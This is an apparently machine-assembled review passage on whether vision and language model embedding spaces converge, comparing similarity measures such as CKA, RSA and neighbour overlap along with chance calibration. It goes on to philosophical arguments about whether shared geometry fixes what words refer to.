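Koepke and colleagues interpreted the size of a cross-modal score by comparing it with the agreement between two models of the same modality, which they treat as a ceiling. They compared 12 language models with DINOv2, using images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and captions of seven lengths written by Gemini.

| Measure | Vision–language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
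|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each class | 77–85% |

The CKA result looks close to convergence, but the RSA result does not. To find out why, the researchers recalculated RSA using only the directions in which each space varied most. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA reached 0.75 with three directions, and adding the rest lowered the score to 0.55. Those three directions account for 80% of the weight in CKA, so CKA mostly measures the part where the two spaces are similar.

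The other directions contain more than noise. Adding them lowered the score for two vision models, or for two language models, by at most 0.02. Models of the same modality therefore arrange the finer detail consistently, but the arrangement differs between vision and language.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities agree on broad categories and diverge within them. The within-class row of the table fits that conclusion poorly, because agreement is closer to the ceiling within classes than across the whole collection. When the researchers replaced each class with its average, RSA between vision and language was 0.79, 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this comparison, the gap within classes is about as large as the gap between classes. Almost all pairs in the full collection are images from different classes, so much of the disagreement must be about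 how individual images compare across classes, such as whether one photograph of a dog is closer to a certain photograph of a cat or of a sofa.

Longer captions narrowed the gap up to a point. On ImageNet, the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, although the longest captions had more than 1,000. On the original 1,024 images from Wikipedia, longer captions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64, where it levelled off at about 250 words. The similarity between language models given the same captions was 0.92 to 0.99.

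This is evidence that missing description does not explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues attribute the gap to the separate Umwelten of vision and language. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers represented each caption by the average of its token vectors, and averaging over several hundred words may blur the added details. The high agreement among language models does not rule this out, since averaging could blur the same details in all of them.

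### A trend that returns with better captions

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tests whether the trend had disappeared because the Wikipedia captions are often short and uninformative. It measures the overlap between 21 language models and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with k = 10 and 1,024 items at a time. The table gives the correlation between this overlap and MMLU scores.

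| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| WIT: short, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI: detailed, human-written, cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |
| DOCCI: full length | 0.66 |

With the DOCCI captions, better language models overlapped more with the vision model. The correlation was also strong for ARC, at 0.73, but was not significant for GSM8K. The researchers suggest that answering MMLU and ARC questions requires knowledge of the world that images also contain, while arithmetic does not. The correlation remained when a language model cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so they conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative, but not long.

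The evidence for this explanation is limited. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.74, which includes every other value in the table. The collections also contain different images, so the captions alone may not explain the difference between WIT and DOCCI.

The group also compared models trained in different ways. Separately trained vision and text-embedding models had an overlap above 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, a collection with concise human captions. This was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders, which was 0.29 on DOCCI and 0.32 on COCO, even though CLIP learned from matched images and captions. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer vision-language model, had a still higher overlap of 0.45 on DOCCI and 0.41 on COCO.

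Beating CLIP is a modest result because CLIP's training brings each image close to its own caption, which doesn't necessarily give images and captions the same neighbours. Its text encoder also reads only 77 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to split long DOCCI captions and average the results. Models of the same modality overlapped at about 0.5, well above any of the separately trained vision-language pairs. The gap was much larger on WIT, where the best layers of DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached 0.143, compared with 0.538 for two vision models.

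About 100 dimensions were enough to preserve most of the cross-modal overlap on WIT, although the language models' full embeddings had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, but stronger compression destroyed the overlap. In the experiment by Koepke and colleagues, by contrast, RSA was highest with three directions. A few directions can separate animals from vehicles and so roughly order the distances in a collection, but finding an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 takes more detail.

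### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict on whether language models that score higher on MMLU and ARC still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement has levelled off, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that the trend persists for newer models. They ran different tests, with different captions, images and vision models.

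The two studies also used different statistical methods. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a line fitted to older models predicted newer ones. The later study calculated a correlation across all 21 of its models, which include older families such as BLOOMZ and the original Llama. Scores that rise among older models and then flatten can have a correlation of 0.66 even if the newer models fall well below the line fitted to the older ones. The correlation therefore shows that capability and agreement are related across the whole range, but not that agreement is still rising among the most capable models.

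Both studies find only a limited relation on the Wikipedia captions and no reliable one for GSM8K. They also find that more informative captions raise the level of agreement, and that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same modality. The later study's overlap of more than 0.3 comes from samples of only 1,024 items, so it does not contradict the collapse among 15 million items.

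Repeating the comparison across language models with the million recaptioned Wikipedia images could address most of the conflict. Koepke and colleagues used those captions to study the size of the collection, but not for this comparison. If overlap rose with capability among recent models, poor captions would be the likely reason for the earlier plateau, since the images would be unchanged. If overlap stayed flat, the DOCCI result would more likely reflect its choice of images or the inclusion of older models.

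## Do whole geometries converge, or only neighbourhoods?

Unrelated embedding spaces rarely score zero on a similarity measure, and the score they get by chance can grow with model size. Rising scores may therefore look like convergence even when larger models have no more in common than smaller ones. Much of the dispute over whether vision and language models share a whole geometry or only neighbourhoods is about how to correct for this chance similarity.

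### What unrelated spaces score

The neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 0.0098 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. It does not depend on the number of dimensions, so wider models gain no advantage.

The chance level of linear CKA depends on the number of dimensions, d. The following estimate is a rough calculation, not a published figure. Suppose every coordinate in both spaces is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so neither space has a preferred direction. Let K and L be the tables of dot products for the two spaces.

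1. A diagonal entry of K is an item's dot product with itself. It is a sum of d squares, so it is close to d, and the n diagonal entries add about nd² to ΣKᵢⱼ².
2. An entry off the diagonal is a sum of d products with random signs. Its average is 0 and its average square is d. There are about n² such entries, and they add about n²d.
3. In ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the diagonal entries again add about nd², but the others cancel out because the two spaces are independent.

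Dividing the last sum by the total of the other two gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With d = 768 dimensions and n = 1,024 items, two spaces of pure noise have a CKA of about 0.43. This comes entirely from the diagonals of the similarity matrices, because every item is similar to itself in both spaces.

Width also inflates CKA when two spaces do share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, measured CKA approaches 1 as the spaces get wider, even if its value for unlimited items is much lower. The last column of this table extends the calculation above to such spaces, again for 1,024 items.

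| Dimensions in each space | CKA of unrelated spaces | CKA of spaces whose true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Trained embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the items: √(p × q)/(n − 1), where p and q are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two centred spaces. In the 768-dimensional noise example, p and q are both about 439, and the formula again gives 0.43. If nearly all the variation lay in about 20 directions, the chance level would be only 0.02, even with 768 dimensions.

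### The best of many layers

Huh and colleagues reported the highest score among all pairs of layers, which tends to rise with the number of pairs even when the scores are due to chance. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 would be 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances of a high score. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of random layers, the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with 2.

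Choosing the best layer pair adds little to neighbour overlap. Their variance formula implies that the overlap between two unrelated spaces varies by about 0.001 around its average of 0.0098, if the 1,024 items are independent. The best of 1,000 such layer pairs would score about 0.013. The highest overlap in the original experiment was 0.16, so neither chance nor the choice of layers can explain it.

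### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly from the models under comparison. For one vision model and one language model, the procedure is:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random partner. Use the same shuffle for all layers, recompute every score and keep the highest.
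3. Repeat step 2 with new shuffles, up to 500 times.
4. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the score 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ. With 500 shuffles, it is the 476th of 501 scores.
5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the real score does not exceed the threshold.

Shuffling destroys the correspondence between images and captions but leaves each space's geometry intact, including its width and preferred directions. The shuffled scores go through the same choice of layers as the real score, so the threshold also allows for that choice. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result works less well, because in the simulations such scores still rose with the number of layers.

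Calibration can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.60 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.50, while a large one has a CKA of 0.66 and a threshold of 0.60. The calibrated scores are 0.20 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one.

### Re-analysing 204 pairs of models

The researchers applied this method to the images, captions and model families of the 2024 experiment, which gave 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each measure, they correlated the scores before and after calibration with the language models' capability.

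| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without the diagonal entries | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit of the best rotation (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Measures of the whole geometry lost about half or more of their correlation with capability, while neighbour overlap kept nearly all of it. This contrast is the main evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis. Comparing videos with their descriptions gave a similar result, but overlap rose clearly with the language model's capability only for the two larger video models.

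Subtracting the chance level from neighbour overlap is almost guaranteed to leave the correlation steady, because that level is small and nearly the same for every pair of models, and subtracting a constant from a set of scores does not change their correlations. The correlation also does not measure how high the overlap is.

All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give. The weaker trend in CKA therefore doesn't show that the geometries are unrelated. Most of the evidence that the match improves with capability did disappear. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, but it is uncertain because the 204 pairs come from only 12 language models. Gröger and colleagues say that they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence, and do not claim to prove or disprove convergence.

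Linear CKA tests whether two spaces match up to an orthogonal map and a change of scale, so the re-analysis removes a reason to think that vision and language models are approaching orthogonal isomorphism. Neighbour overlap tests only the weaker claim that their neighbour graphs are becoming more alike.

The researchers also tested whether the distances between neighbours are similar across models. They used a version of CKA that replaces the dot product of two items with exp(−D/2σ²), where D is their squared distance. Small values of σ restrict the comparison to very close items. At σ = 0.1, calibrated scores were near zero and not significant for most pairs of models. The researchers concluded that different models give items the same neighbours, but not at the same distances.

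That setting, σ = 0.1, may be too narrow to support the conclusion. If the embeddings have length 1, two items with a cosine of 0.8 get a similarity of exp(−20), or about two in a billion. Koepke and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.80 between an image in this collection and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, so almost every item would be similar only to itself, and there would be hardly any distances to compare. At σ = 0.5, the same two items have a similarity of 0.45. The calibrated scores at this setting were above zero, and they rose with model size at first, then levelled off.

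### Is ten out of a thousand a neighbourhood?

Koepke and colleagues object that comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items is a coarse measure. Calibration does not answer this objection, because it removes chance agreement, and they question what the remaining agreement consists of. Chance produces very little agreement in a large collection anyway. The overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is roughly 12,000 times the chance level, but it still means that the two models share fewer than 1% of the ten nearest neighbours.

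Collection size also affects how much more stronger language models overlap with DINOv2 than weaker ones. Among a million items, the models differed less in their overlap, and the stronger ones lost their advantage at k = 10. The advantage returned when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection. They infer that the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that does not both reflect the same coarse overlap.

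The evidence supports the first half of that inference better than the second. Better language models do seem to share more of their nearest 1% of neighbours with vision models, with no sign of a similar trend at finer scales. But overlap among the nearest 1% depends on about 100 dimensions, far more than the three that dominate CKA.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap in larger collections to the measure itself. Suppose the distances from one photograph to 1,000 others are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its ten nearest neighbours are within 0.01. If a language model's distances differ from these by about 0.001, only items near that boundary can enter or leave the group. With 100,000 photographs, the ten nearest are within 0.0001, and differences of the same size replace most of them. The overlap therefore collapses even though the two models disagree by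 the same amount as before.

Their theorem shows that the expected number of replaced neighbours is close to the expected number of items that move across the neighbourhood's boundary in the other model. Adding items shrinks the neighbourhood, so a fixed k compares the models at ever shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues similarly describe overlap at a fixed k as increasingly fine-grained, and the theorem does not refute their finding that fine-grained agreement is poor. However, it implies that scores from collections of different sizes cannot be treated as repeated measurements of one quantity.

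The overlap falls at different rates for different models. Shi and colleagues measured it on collections of 256 to 16,384 COCO images, with k = 10. The last column gives the share of overlap that remains when the collection grows tenfold, calculated from their median slopes.

| Models compared | Slope (log overlap against log size) | Overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One language model, different random starts | −0.01 | 98% |
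| Two vision models | −0.21 | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 27% |
| Unrelated spaces | −1.00 | 10% |

A larger collection alone therefore does not make overlap fall sharply. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Some of that decline was in chance agreement, which is 0.039 for ten neighbours among 256 items, but the overlap above chance also fell by about 85%. This agrees with the earlier finding that models of the same modality keep much more of their overlap.

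The share of the collection covered by the k neighbours affected scores more than k itself. Scores for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10 when both covered the same share. For k = 1, the difference was as much as 19%. Researchers can therefore compare collections of different sizes by fixing the share, as long as k is not too small.

Shi and colleagues also conjecture how overlap behaves at a fixed k as a collection grows without limit. It should approach 1 if the two spaces match locally up to a change of scale, settle between 0 and 1 if one is a smooth distortion of the other, and fall to 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. If they are right, short distances cannot differ freely between spaces whose neighbourhoods match at every scale. The Aristotelian hypothesis would then need to specify a scale, because its strictest version would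 be a claim about local geometry. The conjecture is unproven, and a planned test of the underlying theory on new data did not take place because no candidate estimator passed a preliminary check.

### Separating relations from distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on them. Either difference could explain why their trends differ. To separate the two, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares spaces both locally and globally, first by relations alone and then by relations together with distances.

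Their global measure of relations uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two spaces have in common. In the three-word example, the tree links *dog* to *cat* and *cat* to *car*. Moving *cat* towards *car* gives *cat* a new nearest neighbour but leaves the tree unchanged, so the tree overlap is 1 while the neighbour overlap is 0.67.

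On the same 204 pairs of models, calibrated tree overlap was always significant and generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, and that the Aristotelian hypothesis is too narrow in limiting convergence to neighbourhoods.

To add distances, they give each shared link a weight

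w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a and b are its lengths in the two spaces, after division by a typical large distance in each. (This τ sets the strictness and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.) The weight is 1 if the lengths agree exactly. In the table, the second column shows the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%, and the others show how much of the average calibrated score remains.

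| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the requirement gets stricter, so You et al. put more weight on how they change with model capability. That trend also weakened under stricter requirements, at both scales and for both vision and language models. You et al. found the same pattern with a different definition of distance and with video and text. On this evidence, the main division is between relations and distances rather than between local and global structure.

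The distances could differ only moderately and still produce these results. If every shared link had the same mismatch, a score of 85.6% at τ = 1 would correspond to a difference of about 17% in length. Even that may not be close agreement, since distances in a space with many dimensions are often similar to begin with. The trend may also look flatter because only the few links with almost identical lengths contribute much at the strictest settings, which makes the score noisier and could hide a real trend.

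More seriously, the spanning tree is less global than it appears. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one at the same item would give a shorter tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. This also helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

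The remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, are better evidence of global structure. In at least 93% of pairs, the models shared more of these links than expected by chance. But the tendency for larger models to share more was not statistically significant in BLOOMZ, the family tested (adjusted p = 0.23). So vision and language models share some relations beyond the nearest neighbours, but it is not established that they are converging on them.

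### A lattice of criteria

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because some test stricter criteria than others. They arrange the criteria in a lattice, an ordering in which some criteria imply others and some are not comparable. The lattice adds several steps to the earlier list of four kinds of isomorphism. The table gives its main chain, with the strictest criterion at the top.

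| What must match exactly | Measure that reaches 1 when it does |
|---|---|
| All distances, which amounts to an orthogonal map between centred spaces | Fit of the best rotation |
| All distances up to a common scale | Linear CKA |
| The order of all distances | RSA with ranks |
| The order of the other items by distance from each item | Neighbour overlap at every k |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap at that k |

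Each row implies the rows below it, except for the spanning tree. The order of all distances determines the tree, but the tree and the neighbour sets do not determine each other.

The overlap between real vision and language models is far below 1, so they fail even the weakest criterion in its exact form. The studies compare how far models fall short of each criterion and whether the shortfall shrinks.

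A mathematical model shows how two learners could rank distances in the same order but give them different values. Up to constants, InfoNCE, a standard contrastive objective, learns dot products equal to the pointwise mutual information, while the spectral contrastive loss learns dot products equal to its exponential. If the InfoNCE learner gives two items a squared distance of D, the spectral learner gives them 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)), where t is a constant of the objective.

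In the three-word example, the squared distances are 0.4 for *dog* and *cat*, 0.8 for *cat* and *car*, and 2 for *dog* and *car*. With t = 0.5, the second learner turns them into 0.66, 1.10 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the largest is 2.6 times the smallest instead of 5. More data cannot remove this difference. In simulations with 256 items, pairs of learners almost always ordered the distances among eight test items the same way after about 17 billion training examples, but the mismatch in their scaled distances settled at the predicted level.

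This may explain why neighbours converge when distances do not, a question Gröger and colleagues leave open. It is also a counterexample to the orthogonal version of the hypothesis for learners with different objectives, even when both have unlimited data about the same relations.

Real vision and language models don't seem to follow this pattern. If they did, a single increasing curve would turn one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairs of models. Compared with a straight line, the best curve typically explained at most about another 0.1% of the mismatch in squared distances. Most of the remaining mismatch is therefore about which items are closer than others, so the models differ in the order of distances as well as their size.

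### Does calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. They found that when researchers calibrate the highest score across layers, the layer pair with the highest chance level determines the threshold, even if another pair matches best.

Suppose that a vision model and a small language model match best at a pair of middle layers, with a CKA of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.30. Another pair of layers has a CKA of 0.58 but a chance level of 0.55. The threshold will be about 0.55, so the calibrated score is 0.11. The middle layers would score 0.43 if they were calibrated against their own chance level. With a larger language model, the CKA of the middle layers might rise to 0.66 with the same chance level, while the chance level of the other pair rises to 0.62. The calibrated maximum would still be 0.11, although the middle layers'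 score against their own chance level would rise to 0.51.

The researchers tested four families of language models and correlated model size with the highest CKA across layers.

| Family | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA. In Pythia, where CKA grew faster, the trend survived. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

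The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for any trend to be significant. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score reversed the trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The two groups also disagree about CKA without the diagonal entries. Shi and colleagues prove that its chance score averages zero and typically varies by only about 0.0014 for 1,024 items, so calibration should make little difference. In their tests, calibration changed its correlation with size by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. They used a different correlation and pooled the model families, but neither difference obviously explains such a large drop.

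Trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap can depend on how the embeddings are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and scaled each embedding to length 1. With both steps, the middle layers of BLOOMZ gave correlations with model size of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtraction of the chance level. With scaling alone, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. At least in this family, then, both upward trends depend on the clipping.

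## What isomorphism would show about meaning and representation

If separately trained embedding spaces turned out to be isomorphic up to a rotation, their shared geometry would not by itself show that the models represent the structure of the world, that text alone can fix what words refer to, or that there is one correct representation. Each of these conclusions needs a different further premise.

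### When a matching structure is about something

In machine learning, a representation is any internal encoding a model can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage but point out that philosophers of mind require more of a representation. A mental state that represents dogs is about dogs, and it can be mistaken, as when a horse seen in bad light triggers it.

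The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that correlation cannot explain how a representation can be mistaken, as when a horse is taken for a dog. Suppose part of a network becomes active for every dog and every badly lit horse. Its activity correlates well with dogs, but perfectly with the mixed category "dog or badly lit horse". If correlation determined content, the network would represent the mixed category and would never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Comparing two models does not solve it, because two models that respond to the same dogs and horses match perfectly, whichever category they represent.

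Shared structure can also be trivial. Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structural properties of reality, a view that *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) treats as the start of structural realism. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that purely structural knowledge is almost empty. If all we know is that some relation with a certain pattern holds among a set of things, we know little more than how many things there are. For example, suppose *cat* is close to both *dog* and *car*, which are not close to each other. We can give any three coins the same pattern just by listing which pairs count as related: the first and second, and the first and third.

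Newman's objection doesn't apply to comparisons between two models, because researchers decide in advance which items correspond and which relation to compare, such as distance. It does apply to comparisons between a model and the world, unless someone specifies which relation in the world the distances should match. Some studies specify one, such as a 2021 paper in which Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in three language models with a standard coordinate system for perceived colour. They found a modest but statistically significant match.

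Huh and colleagues also specify a relation, which is how often events occur together. They use "representation of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate our data. This gives their claim content, but the claim concerns only the statistics of events, not every feature of the world.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that even a well-specified match does not by itself make something a representation. Such matches are common, so the system must also use the match, and the match must explain why the system succeeds at a task. His example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity mirrors the layout of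 the surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal, so the rat would go the wrong way if the pattern were distorted.

Williams describes two other ways a language model could match the world. The match could be a coincidence, or the model could match something else, such as patterns in text, which happens to resemble the world and explains the model's behaviour more directly.

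The vectors for the months form a circle in many language models, which makes them a good test of whether a model has captured only text or also something of the world. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a pattern in text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. But the circle survived when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They prove that this happens when a hidden variable controls which words occur together, and the time of year is an obvious candidate. The circle matches both the text and the seasons, because the seasons shape the text from which the vectors are learned.

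To decide which of them the circle represents, we have to look at how the model uses it. Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Older versions derive functions from evolution, which would exclude language models. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions that come from learning and feedback. On his account, a language model could have real representations, but we could not tell what they are about from a similarity score measured apart from any task.

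### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. These intents concern things outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!" Text contains only the expressions, so in their view it lacks the information needed to learn the relation.

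They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reuse replies that B gave to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

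Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could learn which words occur in similar contexts. They deny that it could pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however many messages it had read.

Another of their thought experiments is closer to the isomorphism hypothesis. A language model trains on English text and has a large collection of photographs, but nothing links them to the text. Someone shows the model a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller hold that it could not answer, because the text contains no information about which things in the world its words refer to.

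The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard disputes this. Ramidi and Scharp quote his explanation that people use words together when the things those words refer to occur together in their experience. A language model's space should therefore resemble a space built from perception. If the two are isomorphic, a learner can map one onto the other and find out which percept belongs to which word without anyone pointing anything out.

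Ramidi and Scharp apply this to the octopus by giving it a camera. The octopus turns its pictures into embeddings and tries different maps between them and the islanders' words until one fits. It can then map the vector for *coconut* into the image space and generate a picture of a coconut, even if it has never seen one.

Adding the camera is a concession to Bender and Koller, because the octopus no longer learns from text alone. The text and the camera's causal contact with things together fix the reference of *coconut*. But the reply contradicts their claim about unpaired photographs. Ramidi and Scharp report that the classifier by Schnaus and colleagues, which had no labelled images, identified 51.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, compared with 10% by guessing. Text and unpaired photographs together must therefore contain some information about which words go with which pictures.

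Bender and Koller also considered translation without paired sentences. They wrote that if it became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then have to say that accurate translation does not require understanding. That response is consistent, and they could similarly say that knowing what kind of picture goes with *coconut* is not the same as knowing what A wants when she writes about coconuts.

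Part of the disagreement comes from conflating what a word refers to with whether its user can identify the referent. English speakers have already settled what *coconut* refers to, and the word keeps that reference when the octopus repeats it, whether or not the octopus can identify a coconut. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a language model's words have meaning because patterns in the world, by way of human experience, caused the words' patterns of use. If so, the octopus's messages about coconuts are meaningful even without the camera. Bender and Koller would agree that A can make sense of the messages, but they attribute this to A's own work as a listener.

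The reply also assumes that talk about things follows the pattern of the things themselves. Bender and Koller give the counterexample that people rarely mention that a dog has four legs, because nearly all dogs do. Williams adds that we often talk about absent, past, possible or fictional things. These differences between talk and the world limit how closely a text space can match a perceptual one.

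### The four corners of a square

Symmetry that can make unpaired matching fail can also leave what words refer to undetermined. Suppose the vectors for *spring*, *summer*, *autumn* and *winter* lie at the corners of a square, in that order, and so do the average embeddings of photographs from the four seasons. A learner who knows only the distances has 24 ways to match the words with the photographs. Eight preserve every distance, because the first word can go to any of the four corners, its neighbour to either of the two adjacent corners, and the other two words then have only one place each. Only one of the eight is correct. Another matches each word with photographs of the following season, and a third swaps spring and autumn.

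More text of the same kind would let us measure the square more precisely, but there would still be eight possible matchings. Knowing what some of the words refer to reduces that number.

| Words whose referents the learner knows | Matchings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| *Summer* | 2 |
| *Summer* and *winter* | 2 |
| *Summer* and *autumn* | 1 |

*Winter* adds nothing to *summer* because it lies at the opposite corner, where distance alone already places it.

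Real spaces contain nearly symmetric parts. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, 24 of the 479,001,600 possible matchings would preserve every distance. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the analysis of the months to other symmetries, such as those of the 24 major and minor chords. Moving every chord up by the same interval preserves the relations among them, and so does a reflection that exchanges major and minor. If the statistics of music had exactly these symmetries, nothing in the geometry of the chords would distinguish C major from the other 23.

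However, a symmetry among a few words doesn't leave their reference open if their relations to other words break it. *December* is close to *Christmas* and *July* is not, so rotating the circle of months by five places, which moves *July* to *December*'s position, changes their distances to *Christmas*. For reference to remain open, a rearrangement would have to preserve the distances among all the words at once, which is much less likely in a vocabulary of thousands.

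The irregularities also have to be larger than the mismatch between the two spaces. Suppose each corner of the square is at distance 1 from the centre, and one corner moves out to 1.1 in both spaces. Only two matchings now preserve every distance, but the incorrect quarter-turn changes no distance by more than 0.1. If the two models' distances differ by about that much for other reasons, the quarter-turn may fit better than the correct matching.

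The evidence suggests that some real spaces are irregular enough. Text embeddings can be translated almost perfectly without paired examples when the encoders are similar. For words and images, Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Roads and Love in which the correct matching became easier to recognise as the number of concepts grew. A few known words also help a great deal. Aho and colleagues simulated a child matching two new words to two new images by comparing them with concepts the child already knows. Accuracy was about 80% with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

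Blind matching between separate vision and language models has worked only for some small sets of classes. To determine what most ordinary words refer to, the models' embedding spaces would have to match in finer detail than has been shown so far.

### Concepts organised as people organise them

In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared language models with human knowledge stored in a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph records facts as links between items, such as a link from a city to its country. Researchers can turn the graph into an embedding space by training vectors to reflect these links. The study used three such spaces, all built from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia.

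One study embedded 20,000 common English words with 21 language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. It reduced the spaces to equal dimensions, fitted a Procrustes map to 80% of the words and tested it on the other 4,000. With the best model, OpenAI's embedding model ada-002, the correct item was among the 50 nearest for more than 60% of the test words, compared with 1.25% by chance. Within each model family, larger models usually matched better.

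The match was weaker for proper names. With the largest OPT model and the most favourable graph embedding, the score was 53% for common words, 38% for places and 26% for people's names. This bears on the debate about reference, since a place name usually has a more definite referent than a common noun.

Christiansen and colleagues conclude that language models partly understand language, in the sense that they have inferential semantics, which concerns how words relate to one another and what follows from what. The results are good evidence of that, but they do not settle whether text fixes reference. The researchers fitted the maps to known pairs, so the experiment did not test whether geometry alone could identify the referents. Wikidata is also a human product, and its facts overlap with what people write in encyclopedias and elsewhere. A model that had learned human descriptions of the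 world would match Wikidata whether or not those descriptions were accurate. The models are now several generations old, so the study provides little evidence about whether the trend with size has continued.

### Shared structure without Platonism

Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared structure but reject the Platonic interpretation of it. They distinguish five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate.

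| Claim | Other claims it requires |
|---|---|
| Spaces from different sources share a structure | None |
| The shared structure is growing | That it exists |
| The shared structure accurately represents the world | That it exists |
| Its accuracy is increasing | That it is accurate |
| It represents the fundamental structure of reality | That it is accurate |

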